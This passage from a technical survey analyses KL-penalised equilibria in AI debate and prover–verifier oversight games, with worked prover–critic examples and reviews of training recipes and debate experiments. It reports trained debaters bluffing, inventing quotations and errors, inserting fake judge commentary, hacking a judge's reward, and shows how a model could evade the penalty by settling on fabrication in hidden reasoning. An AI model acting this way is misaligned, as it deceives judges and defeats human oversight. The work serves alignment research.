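Adding the four inequalities cancels every payoff and leaves −β times the sum of the same four divergences on both sides. This is a contradiction, because a number cannot be greater than itself. If only one player's policy differs between the two equilibria, two of the inequalities become equalities and the contradiction remains. The argument also works if the players have different values of β.

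Irving and colleagues needed every equilibrium of debate to be honest, and an ordinary zero-sum game can have many equilibria. The penalised game has only one, but being unique does not guarantee that it is honest.

If the anchor is uniform over N responses, KL(π || ρ) equals ln N minus the entropy of π, so the penalty acts as an entropy bonus. The equilibrium is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995 to describe imperfect players, who choose an action less often the lower its expected payoff. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case and extends the results to other anchors. The extension matters for language because strings sampled uniformly from all 500-token strings are almost always gibberish.

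### How far the equilibrium is from Nash and from the anchors

If the anchors form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, they are also the only equilibrium of the penalised game for every β > 0. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a player that leaves its anchor while the other stays cannot increase its payoff, and it incurs a positive KL penalty. The anchors are therefore an equilibrium of the penalised game, which has only one. This holds whether the anchors are honest or dishonest.

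Language models almost never meet the condition exactly, because they give every response some probability, and such a policy is a best reply only if all responses earn the same payoff. An honest reference that sometimes writes a clumsy argument is not in equilibrium, so training in the game will move the policy away from it.

When the anchors are not in equilibrium, the penalty limits how much a player could still gain by deviating. Let x be any single response. Always giving x has a KL divergence of ln(1/ρ₁(x)) from the anchor. Since π₁ is the best policy in the penalised game,

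u(π₁, π₂) − β · KL(π₁ || ρ₁) ≥ u(x, π₂) − β · ln(1/ρ₁(x)).

Rearranging, and dropping a term that is never positive, gives

u(x, π₂) − u(π₁, π₂) ≤ β · ln(1/ρ₁(x)).

For a particular 500-token text, the right-hand side can be hundreds of times β, which is too large to be a useful bound when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But the same argument applies to a whole class of responses. If the reference model gives responses in that class with total probability p, a player gains at most β · ln(1/p) by switching to them. For example, if the reference model tells a certain kind of lie with probability one in a million and β is 0.05, switching to that kind of lie gains at most 0.69.

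*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves this second result for two-player zero-sum games. It also proves that if payoffs span a range D, a player's KL divergence from its anchor is at most D/β in the long run. At equilibrium, this holds because staying at the anchor incurs no penalty, so a player's penalty can't exceed the payoff it gains by moving away. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, the limit is 20 nats. A player needs only about 14 nats to always tell a lie that its anchor tells one time in a million.

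Raising β therefore keeps the players closer to their anchors but makes them more exploitable, while lowering it brings them closer to a Nash equilibrium. Whether a higher or lower β is better for honesty depends on the game.

### piKL and human-like play

Jacob and colleagues designed an algorithm, piKL-Hedge, to find such equilibria. Their anchor was a model trained to imitate human players, and they wanted an agent that was strong but still played like a person. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

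1. For each action, a player adds up the payoffs the action would have earned against the opponents' moves so far.
2. In round t, it plays each action x with probability proportional to exp( (total payoff of x + t · β · ln ρ(x)) / (1/η + t · β) ), where η is a learning rate.
3. It samples an action, sees what the opponents did, and updates the totals.

In early rounds, the 1/η term limits how strongly the player's policy responds to payoffs. After many rounds the term hardly matters, and the rule approaches the anchor times the exponential of the average payoff divided by β. The final policy is the average of the player's policies over all rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach the KL-regularized equilibrium.

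The main test was Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, played without negotiation. With β at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model did, and scored 1.4 times as much. With β at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than unpenalised search and predicted human moves about 6% better. In games among a mixed pool of eight agents, it averaged 32.9% of the points, against 7.9% for the imitation model and 31.3% for the best unpenalised search.

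In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search guided by a human imitation model. This kind of search behaves roughly like a KL penalty with the divergence taken in the opposite direction. For chess players rated around 1900, search raised the accuracy of move prediction from 53.2% to 54.3%. The model with search also won 88% of games against the imitation model alone. A moderate amount of search made the model stronger, and also more like strong humans, because they plan ahead too.

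These results give some hope that an anchored debater could argue better than its reference while still arguing like an honest person. However, the reward in chess measures exactly whether a player wins, whereas a judge can reward a debater for a lie. The Diplomacy search also considered at most 30 actions per player, chosen from those most likely under the imitation model. This ruled out very unusual moves before the penalty applied, much as a ratio cap would. Accuracy at predicting the most common move is also little evidence about rare moves, and rare behaviour is what matters for honesty.

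### A prover and a critic

A small invented game shows how the equilibrium depends on β. A prover either argues honestly or deceives, and a critic either scrutinises the proof or lets it pass. The critic chooses without knowing whether the proof is honest, because it can only find out by scrutinising it. An honest prover wins 60% of the time whatever the critic does. A deceptive one wins 30% of the time under scrutiny and 90% without it. The critic wins whenever the prover loses. The prover's anchor deceives 1% of the time, and the critic's anchor scrutinises 20% of the time.

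Without a penalty, the prover is honest in every Nash equilibrium. If it ever deceived, the critic's best reply would be to scrutinise every proof, and deception would then win only 30% of the time. Honesty is the prover's best reply only if the critic scrutinises at least half the time, which limits deception's win rate to 60%.

With penalties, let q be the rate of deception and s the rate of scrutiny. Deceiving gains the prover 0.9 − 0.6s − 0.6, or 0.3 − 0.6s. Scrutinising gains the critic 0.6q, because it helps only against deception. The equilibrium formulas become

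ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.01/0.99) + (0.3 − 0.6s)/β,

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.6q/β.

The table gives the solution for several values of β and, for comparison, the deception rate if the critic stayed frozen at its anchor.

| β | Deception | Scrutiny | Deception with a frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 25% | 5.8% |
| 0.05 | 6.2% | 34% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 4.0% | 45% | 99% |
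| 0.005 | 1.2% | 50% | over 99.9% |

Weakening the KL penalty always increases deception against a frozen critic, but against a learning critic, deception peaks at around β = 0.05 and declines as β decreases further. The two cases therefore differ greatly at small β.

The cause is that, at the anchors, deceiving would gain the prover 0.18, while scrutinising would gain the critic only 0.006, since there is so little deception to catch. At β = 0.05, these gains multiply the prover's odds of deceiving by 37 and the critic's odds of scrutinising by only 1.13. The critic starts to respond only after deception has become more common. When β is very small, a little deception is enough to make the critic scrutinise half the time, and the equilibrium rate of deception is then about 2.3β.

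When β is below 0.0043, the prover deceives less often than its anchor because the critic lowers the reward for lying below the reward for honesty. With a fixed reward, a KL penalty could never make the prover less likely than the anchor to tell the lie the judge scores highest.

### What decides the outcome

The decline at small β depends on deception losing when the critic scrutinises. Suppose instead that a deceptive prover wins 70% of the time even under scrutiny, perhaps because the judge cannot follow the critic's objection. Deception is then always a better strategy than honesty, and in the unpenalised equilibrium the prover deceives every time.

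| β | Deception wins 30% under scrutiny | Deception wins 70% under scrutiny | Deception wins 30%, and the critic's anchor scrutinises 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.2% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 4.0% | 62% | 0.05% |
| 0.005 | 1.2% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |

Only a strong penalty protects honesty when deception wins 70% of the time, but a very weak penalty works better when deception wins 30%. Developers therefore need to know whether honest play is an equilibrium of the original game before they can tell whether to raise or lower β. That is the central claim of debate, that lies are harder to tell than to refute, so developers who use the anchor still have to rely on it. The two games can also look alike at moderate penalty strengths, differing by a tenth of a percentage point at β = 1.

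The last column shows the effect of a critic anchor that scrutinises more often. Scrutiny never reduces the critic's payoff in this game, so the critic scrutinises at least as often as its anchor. If the anchor scrutinises at least half the time, deception therefore never has a higher payoff than honesty, and the prover deceives less than its anchor at every β.

The anchor could realistically be passive, because a reference fine-tuned on vetted honest debates would have been trained on few examples of critics exposing lies. Developers could counter this by adding examples in which honest critics catch deceptive provers, or by giving the critic a weaker penalty than the prover. With β at 0.05 for the prover and 0.01 for the critic, the equilibrium rate of deception falls from 6.2% to 1.9%.

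However, the critic in this game cannot lie, whereas the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained invented quotations when the judge was weak enough. A critic with a lighter penalty might falsely accuse honest provers, which would lower the payoff for honesty and make deception more attractive.

### Whether learning reaches the equilibrium

Two learners may not settle at an equilibrium even when the game has only one. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) study players who choose each action according to its total payoff so far. They prove that if the equilibrium requires the players to mix all their actions, then from most starting points the policies keep returning close to where they started. Only the policies' average over time converges, and averaging many versions of a neural network is difficult.

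Perolat and colleagues show that a KL penalty of the right form stops the cycling when learning is in continuous time, and that the distance to the penalised equilibrium then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−βt). This is the best theoretical argument for anchoring both players, because a sufficiently strong penalty would damp the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters drift back into lying.

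The penalty also moves the equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a biased version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In their version, both players choose the first option 85% of the time at the Nash equilibrium. With uniform anchors and β at 10, one player would choose it 43% of the time and the other 63%.

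Magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm of Sokota and colleagues, makes the roles of different KL terms clearer. At each step, a player maximises

payoff − β · KL(π || anchor) − (1/η) · KL(π || current policy).

Only the term for the anchor, called the magnet, affects where the players end up. The last term limits the size of each step, so it affects only how quickly they get there. In a one-shot zero-sum game, the players' distance from the KL-regularized equilibrium provably shrinks by a constant factor per step. If β is zero, simple versions of the method cycle or diverge.

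The guarantee becomes weak for small β. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest step size the theorem allows is β, and at that step size each step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + β²). Halving the distance takes up to about 277 steps at β = 0.05 and up to about 28,000 at β = 0.005. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response and both are penalised for leaving a fixed reference. In that result, each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηβ, but the step size η has to be small when β is small.

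These theorems assume exact steps and known payoffs. When Perolat and colleagues trained neural networks to play a simplified poker game, training could diverge when the penalty was low. Of the outcomes in the prover–critic game, training is therefore least likely to reach the honest one at β = 0.005. If a run stopped early, the prover could have learned to deceive before the critic had responded.

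*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in an early experiment on debates between language models. A game played in sentences has an enormous number of actions. If a player can only ask for the single best reply to its opponent's past play, no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret, which is the amount by which the player falls short of the best fixed action in hindsight. If the player adds random noise to the payoffs before picking the best reply, an efficient algorithm exists, and its regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. Gumbel noise, a common choice, makes the player's choice follow the exponential formula with a uniform anchor, which connects this method to quantal response equilibrium.

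To test the idea, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 debate 100 reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could see the passage, but the judge, also GPT-3.5, could not. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge reported the probability it gave each answer. In the control condition, both debaters always wrote their most probable text. In the other conditions, the researchers added noise to the probabilities the debaters saw, sampled the debaters' text at a temperature of 0.8, or did both. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer significantly more often than in the control (p = 0.045).

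The evidence is weak. The test was one-tailed, and a p-value of 0.045 is not strong when three conditions are compared with one control. Nobody trained the debaters, so the experiment doesn't show where training would lead. Adding noise is also different from anchoring to an honest model, although sampling at a temperature of 0.8 keeps a debater closer to its usual way of writing than always taking the most probable word.

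### Debates with several speeches

The uniqueness proof assumes that each player chooses one response and that its penalty depends only on its own policy. The second assumption no longer strictly holds if a critic reads the prover's solution before replying, because the critic's average penalty then also depends on which solutions the prover writes. The equilibrium is still unique in this simple case, because the critic has one best reply to each solution, and the prover has one best policy given those replies.

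The proof is harder for longer games with hidden information, but Perolat and colleagues restore it in two ways. One divides each penalty by the probability that the opponent's play leads to the current situation, so the expected penalty no longer depends on the opponent. The other adds each player's penalty to its opponent's reward, which keeps the game exactly zero-sum.

The second method is easier to use with sampled games, but in a debate it would let a debater earn reward by steering its opponent into situations where arguing well requires the opponent to depart from its anchor. An honest debater facing a strange accusation might have to write something its reference model would be very unlikely to write, and its accuser would earn reward for that even if the judge ignored the accusation.

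Developers who train language models usually penalise each token, which corresponds to applying the penalty at every decision. Sokota and colleagues note that the resulting equilibrium generally differs from the equilibrium under a single penalty on the whole strategy, and they could not prove that magnetic mirror descent converges to it. The algorithm converged in their experiments on four small games, the largest with 9,300 positions before the end of play.

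The theory also doesn't fully cover oversight games in which one model plays both roles, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because an update to one player changes the other. Nor does it fully cover prover–verifier games. When the prover's answer is right, both players want the same thing, so that part of the game isn't zero-sum and can have several penalised equilibria. The prover and verifier could, for example, settle on a private code. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) studies a cooperative game in which a speaker refers to something and a listener guesses what it is. It uses piKL-Hedge with the ordinary meanings of words as the anchor, and the resulting equilibria match human judgments about implied meaning at least as well as standard models do. An anchor can therefore help keep cooperating models intelligible, whether or not it makes them honest.

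### Fixed and moving anchors

A fixed anchor leaves the players short of a Nash equilibrium. Researchers who build game-playing systems usually want the Nash equilibrium itself, so they move the anchor. Perolat and colleagues solve the penalised game, make the solution the new anchor, and repeat. At every round, the players' total KL divergence from the Nash equilibrium falls by at least the amount they moved:

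Σ KL(π* || new policy) ≤ Σ KL(π* || old policy) − Σ KL(new policy || old policy),

where π* is the Nash equilibrium and each sum is over the two players. They prove convergence when every Nash equilibrium mixes all available actions, and conjecture that it holds in general. Later work named the method regularized Nash dynamics. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) credits a version of it with human-level play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) uses the same idea and proves that each update brings the anchor closer to the equilibrium.

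The evidence for moving anchors in magnetic mirror descent is only experimental. Sokota and colleagues found that either moving the magnet or gradually weakening the penalty led to Nash equilibria in small games. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that neither variant has a known convergence proof and that a fixed magnet always leaves the policy exploitable.

In an oversight game, a moving anchor removes the protection the reference was meant to give. Each time the anchor moves, the player multiplies its current odds of choosing one action over another by the exponential of their payoff difference divided by β. After k rounds, its odds are the same as if it had played against the average of its past opponents with a fixed penalty of β/k toward the original reference. That reference still has some influence after five rounds but hardly any after five hundred.

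The next table shows this applied to the prover–critic game at β = 0.05, starting from the original anchors. Both anchors move after every round in one version, and only the critic's anchor moves in the other.

| Round | Deception wins 30% under scrutiny, both anchors move | Same game, only the critic's moves | Deception wins 70% under scrutiny, both anchors move | Same game, only the critic's moves |
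|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 82% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 97% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 99.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 9.9% |

Moving both anchors removes deception almost completely if honest play is the equilibrium, but makes the prover deceive nearly every time if deception is the equilibrium. This happens even though the prover stays close to its latest anchor in each round. Moving only the critic's anchor gives reasonable results in both games. In the game where deception beats scrutiny, the deception rate approaches 6.9%. At that rate, the critic scrutinises every proof and the prover's fixed anchor keeps deception from rising further. As before, this assumes that the critic can't gain by lying.

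Developers can move an anchor without intending to. If they train a debater, release it, and use it as the reference for the next debater, they are slowly running regularized Nash dynamics. Each model could diverge only slightly from its reference while the series drifted towards whatever the game rewards. To notice this, they would have to keep the first reference and measure each new model against it.

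## What the penalty costs in honest skill, and where it can be applied

Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference limits how far a debater can drift into dishonesty. It also limits how much honest skill the debater can gain, because arguing better than the reference also means diverging from it. The size of this loss depends partly on which text and which players developers apply the penalty to.

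### Distance without direction

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that two policies give to each response, not on the response's content. If a true objection and an invented one are equally rare under the reference, learning to make either one with the same probability adds the same number of nats to the penalty.

Suppose a critic reads a flawed proof. One in 100 of the reference model's critiques identifies the real flaw, one in 100 is a bluff about an invented error, and no other critique persuades the judge. A critic that learns to find the flaw every time diverges from the reference by at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and so does one that learns to bluff every time.

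The penalty can favour keeping the bluffs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when a response can only win or lose, the closest policy to the reference that always wins is the reference restricted to its winning responses. Each of these becomes 1/A times as likely, where A is the reference's chance of winning, so the divergence is ln(1/A). Here A is 2%, so the divergence is 3.9 nats, and half of this policy's critiques are bluffs. Winning every time without bluffing adds 0.7 nats to the divergence. In general, if honest responses make up a fraction h of the reference's winning ones, winning only with honest responses adds ln(1/h). If h is one tenth and β is 0.05, this lowers the net reward by 0.115, slightly less than the value of one of the judge's eight votes.

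Finding a real flaw is often harder than inventing a fake one. In the next example, the reference model bluffs 50 times as often as it finds the flaw, but the judge can follow a real objection and rewards it more than a bluff.

| Critique | Judge's reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague complaint | 0.3 | 94.9% | 92.5% | 23.2% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
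| Bluff | 0.7 | 5% | 7.3% | 66.9% | 47.7% | 0.2% |
| Real flaw | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.9% | 52.0% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.1 the penalty produces a critic that mostly bluffs, although the judge prefers the truth. The critic raises the real flaw more often than the bluff only when β is below about 0.051. If the labels are swapped, so that the 0.7 row is a modest honest objection and the 0.9 row is an ingenious lie, every number in the table stays the same, but β = 0.02 becomes the worst setting instead of the best.

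Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same criticism of the penalty in ordinary preference training. They argue that it limits how far the policy moves but treats all departures alike, so raising β makes training safer but reduces exploration.

The loss is clearest in experiments on mathematics, where the reward is correctness, so any drop in score is a loss of honest skill. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1, and larger values gave lower scores. Debaters could lose more honest skill, because the judge may reward it only weakly and the penalty easily outweighs a small reward. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he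 learned slowly, although he learned to recognise correct solutions well when they trained him only to classify them.

### What current recipes do with the KL term

Much of today's training for reasoning uses GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. GRPO originally included a KL penalty toward a reference model, but many newer recipes leave it out.

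*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, drops the KL penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning moves far from where it started, so the restriction seems unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, found that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference in memory used computing power for little benefit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as further cases where developers left the penalty out. *Olmo 3* (2025) still reports the divergence, which grew gradually during training. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide when a question needs long reasoning, sets β to zero because the model has to learn behaviours that its starting point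 rarely produces, such as answering quickly.

Other recipes keep the penalty, mostly to stabilise training:

- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.
- *APO* (2025), which trains models on images and text, reports that a model without the penalty learned faster at first but later got worse at reasoning, and did less well on general benchmarks throughout. Its explanation is that the model forgot earlier knowledge.
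- *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, keeps a penalty toward its supervised version to prevent degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".
- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it for stability, for variety and to limit overfitting to spurious rewards. But the penalty came to dominate late in training, so the recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model.
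- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the latest version of the policy that generated the training data, in experiments that start from scratch and have no other reference. Without this term, errors rose during training.

Few of these choices show whether the penalty protects honesty. A β of 0.0001 prevents collapse but would hardly discourage a lie. With rewards between 0 and 1, always telling a lie that the reference tells once in a million responses would lower the net reward by only 0.0014. Replacing the reference with newer copies also keeps training stable, but it gives up the fixed honest starting point, as the prover–critic game showed. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) goes further, using the reference model to make minimal corrections to the policy's own outputs and treating the corrected text as the target, so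 the policy can move far from the original reference.

The case for dropping the penalty is also weaker in oversight games than in mathematics, because a debate judge is much closer to a learned reward model than to an answer key. *DAPO* checks final answers by rule, so there is little need to keep the policy close to the region where the reward is reliable. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes the penalty as critical when a learned model supplies the reward, and as possibly unnecessary in reasoning tasks.

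The argument from exploration does apply to oversight games, however. People want to use these games for questions on which the trained model will need arguments that its reference would rarely find. Restoring a penalty strong enough to matter for honesty would limit the changes that these recipes removed it to allow.

### What the software penalises

The KL term in a standard library may not apply the penalty that the theory describes. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training programs estimate the divergence from sampled text. They can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it as a separate term to the loss, the quantity that the program minimises. Shah and colleagues compared two estimators in each of these two positions.

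The simplest estimator is the log-ratio ln(π/ρ) for each sampled token. Subtracting it from the reward gives the right gradient on average, but putting it in the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, which adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference model. Some of Shah and colleagues' runs with the log-ratio in the loss became unstable, and the stable ones scored about the same as runs with no penalty.

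The other estimator, r − 1 − ln r with r = ρ/π, is less noisy, and GRPO usually puts it in the loss. At each token, this gives the gradient of KL(reference || trained) instead of the intended KL(trained || reference). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

This matters for honesty because the correction for each sampled token is multiplied by r, so a token that is likely under the trained model but very unlikely under the reference gets almost no correction. The table compares the two directions for a debater that learns to write a deceptive single-token phrase half the time.

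| Reference writes the phrase | KL(trained, reference) | KL(reference, trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 0.69 nats |

In the second direction it hardly matters how honest the reference was. As noted earlier, though, this direction is the better guard against omission.

In Shah and colleagues' tests, putting the simple estimator in the reward worked best. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics with it than with GRPO's usual form, and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training. The version that is theoretically correct for anchoring to an honest model therefore also seems to lose less skill.

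### Whole responses, tokens and claims

A penalty on the whole response limits the total divergence but not where it falls, so a policy can use all of it on one decisive lemma. A separate limit on each token would prevent that, but a debater could then slant many word choices slightly without exceeding any limit. An average over tokens is the weakest choice, because a debater can lower its average by adding ordinary filler while keeping the deceptive sentence.

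Some developers relax the penalty on certain tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one digit longer than those it had trained on. Success depended on a few tokens where the model's predictions were unusually uncertain and it had to depart from its earlier training. Under a standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens kept falling back to its initial level. Weighting each token's penalty by the reference model's confidence let the model keep what it had learned, and it did significantly better.

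This change would be dangerous for an honesty anchor because it would loosen the penalty where the reference is uncertain, and the reference may be uncertain about whether to concede a weak step or gloss over it. Vassoyan and colleagues tested the change on addition problems with checkable answers, where the extra freedom could lead only to correct or incorrect sums.

Developers could also penalise only some features of the text. Divergence can be split into divergence between groups and divergence within them for any grouping of responses, not just the earlier one into deceptive and other responses. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies this split to responses grouped by the class a parser assigns them. In a debate, a program could extract the claims from each speech, and developers could penalise only changes in how often each set of claims appears. Harmless changes in style,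 which otherwise add up over a long answer, would then add nothing to the penalty.

The penalty would also miss anything the program does not extract, including emphasis, insinuation and the order of the evidence. Estimating how often the reference makes a rare claim could take millions of samples. And a penalty on claims, like one on words, does not distinguish honest claims from dishonest ones, because a critic that finds a real flaw also makes a claim that the reference seldom made. To distinguish them, the program would have to record whether the model believes each claim. If developers could do that reliably, they would do better to penalise the claims the model disbelieves directly.

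### Hidden reasoning and visible argument

Reasoning models write out private working before they answer. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, neither the judge nor the opponent reads this working.

Penalising both the reasoning and the visible argument covers deceptive plans as well as deceptive speech. It also limits honest skill the most, since current recipes aim to change the long reasoning. Penalising only the visible argument leaves the model free to reason, but the penalty is then easy to evade, because the reference usually computes the argument's probability with the trained model's reasoning in its context. Suppose the reference fabricates a quotation in one argument in 1,000, but in half of its arguments when the preceding reasoning has settled on fabrication. A debater that always decides to fabricate in its private reasoning, and then does so, adds 0.69 nats of KL in the visible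 argument instead of 6.9.

Developers could avoid this by sampling reasoning from the reference and averaging the argument's probability over the samples. The estimate would be poor for a long argument, because almost none of the sampled reasoning would lead to that exact wording. If the penalty covered only the reasoning, the model could still bluff in the argument, because it can bluff without planning to in its reasoning.

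### Prover, critic or both

Anchoring only the prover lets the critic learn to expose lies, but also to invent errors. Anchoring both makes the critic less likely to invent errors but slows its learning, and slower critic learning allowed more deception at equilibrium in the earlier prover–critic game. If one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, developers cannot anchor one role without affecting the other, because a penalty on Alice's text changes weights that Bob also uses.

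Kenton and colleagues used a word limit on critiques and rebuttals to keep their game balanced. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased toward longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left him too little room to explain subtle errors. A KL penalty would discourage length only indirectly. If the reference stops at the end of each paragraph with probability one half, a critic that always writes ten more paragraphs adds 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 nats, however long the paragraphs are. Like a KL penalty, a word limit doesn't distinguish honest critiques from dishonest ones, but it targets a known weakness of this judge, while a KL penalty acts on every change from the reference.

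### What the reference is shown

The reference need not receive the same information as the debater. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) trains an agent together with a default policy that serves as its reference, and hides part of the situation from the default policy. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* explains that a learned reference that received everything would copy the agent, and the penalty would vanish. When the reference lacks some information, the penalty discourages the agent from relying on that information. These experiments used simulated control tasks and aimed for faster learning and behaviour that transfers between tasks.

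The honest reference model is frozen, so it cannot learn to copy the debater, but hiding information from it could still be useful. Carro and colleagues' models often switched to the side that a described judge was likely to favour. If developers hide the judge's description from the reference, a debater that chooses one of four equally likely arguments to suit each judge adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the KL divergence. Hiding the description does not increase the penalty for flattery that works on every judge, because that flattery does not depend on the description.

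Hiding the evidence from the reference would be a mistake. If the debater quotes a ten-digit figure from a document that is missing from the reference's prompt, the reference assigns each digit a probability of about one tenth, so the figure adds about 23 nats to the penalty whether it is real or invented. With the document in its prompt, the reference assigns a high probability to the real figure and a very low one to the invented figure. Hiding the opponent's last speech would similarly raise the penalty on honest rebuttals. A sensible rule is to show the reference whatever an honest argument may depend on, and to hide facts about the judge that should make no difference.

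### Only where the judge is unreliable

Developers can also vary the penalty according to how reliable the reward is. *GARDO* does this for image generators with a gated and adaptive KL penalty that uses disagreement among several reward models as a sign of uncertainty. Generators trained this way learned as fast as those trained without a penalty, and they scored much better on quality measures not used in training. Ono and colleagues leave out the KL penalty and give less weight to responses for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. Their method beat the alternatives in most settings on two preference benchmarks.

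Both approaches preserve honest skill where the reward is sound. In an oversight game, they would still allow lies that the judge is confidently wrong about. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies exploited errors shared by all the reward models in a group.

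## What happened when debaters and provers were trained

Most researchers who have trained debaters or provers wanted to know whether a weak judge reaches better answers as a result. Only some of them used a KL penalty, but their results show how debaters and provers change when training constrains them little or not at all.

In the prover–verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same training therefore improved both honest explanation and deception, depending on the role in the prompt. Every method used the same small KL coefficient, so the results do not show what the penalty contributed.

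In two early projects, Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters through self-play. Both used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and, as Kenton and colleagues point out, made debaters defend the wrong answer half the time. Arnesen and colleagues reported that training made the judge more accurate. But an honest reference model would concede when assigned the wrong answer.

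### Gemini debaters and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a much more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of a difficult American school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

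The model trained without an opponent peaked at 72.6% accuracy on held-out problems, and the model trained through debate peaked at 74.7%. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without an opponent and direct reward. The first two figures pool three runs without an opponent and four debate runs, while the direct-reward figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak without an opponent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

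The larger difference came after the peak. Accuracy levelled off with debate, but without an opponent it fell while the judge's reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues also tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are no better than chance. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0, even if most answers are right and its accuracy is therefore high. The coefficient declined steadily without an opponent and stayed stable for much longer with one.

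Kenton and colleagues call their training algorithm proprietary and mention no KL term, reference model or measured divergence. The missing divergence measurement matters for the comparison because they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Her policy may have moved away from its starting point more slowly, which could explain some of the delay in hacking but not the higher peak. Plotting the judge's reliability against divergence would show whether debate prevented hacking or only postponed it.

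An anchor might have discouraged Alice's most common trick, which was inserting commentary that seemed to come from the judge. Suppose the reference model did this in one of every 1,000 solutions. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would use the trick more than half the time only if it raised the reward by at least 0.35, or about three of the judge's eight votes. At β = 0.01, less than one extra vote would be enough.

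Kenton and colleagues also tested whether models keep following instructions through training. They told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first she complied, and sometimes her visible solution mentioned the instruction. Training then raised her accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction, and her behaviour became indistinguishable from that of an Alice who never received it. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training.

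In these experiments, a prompt affected only where training started. A KL penalty would maintain the prompt's influence during training if the reference model received the same prompt. This would have helped preserve Bob's instruction to confirm correct solutions, which the reward overrode, but it would also have slowed Alice's return to correct answers. The experiments therefore show that reward overrides a prompt when there is no such penalty, but they do not show what happens when there is one.

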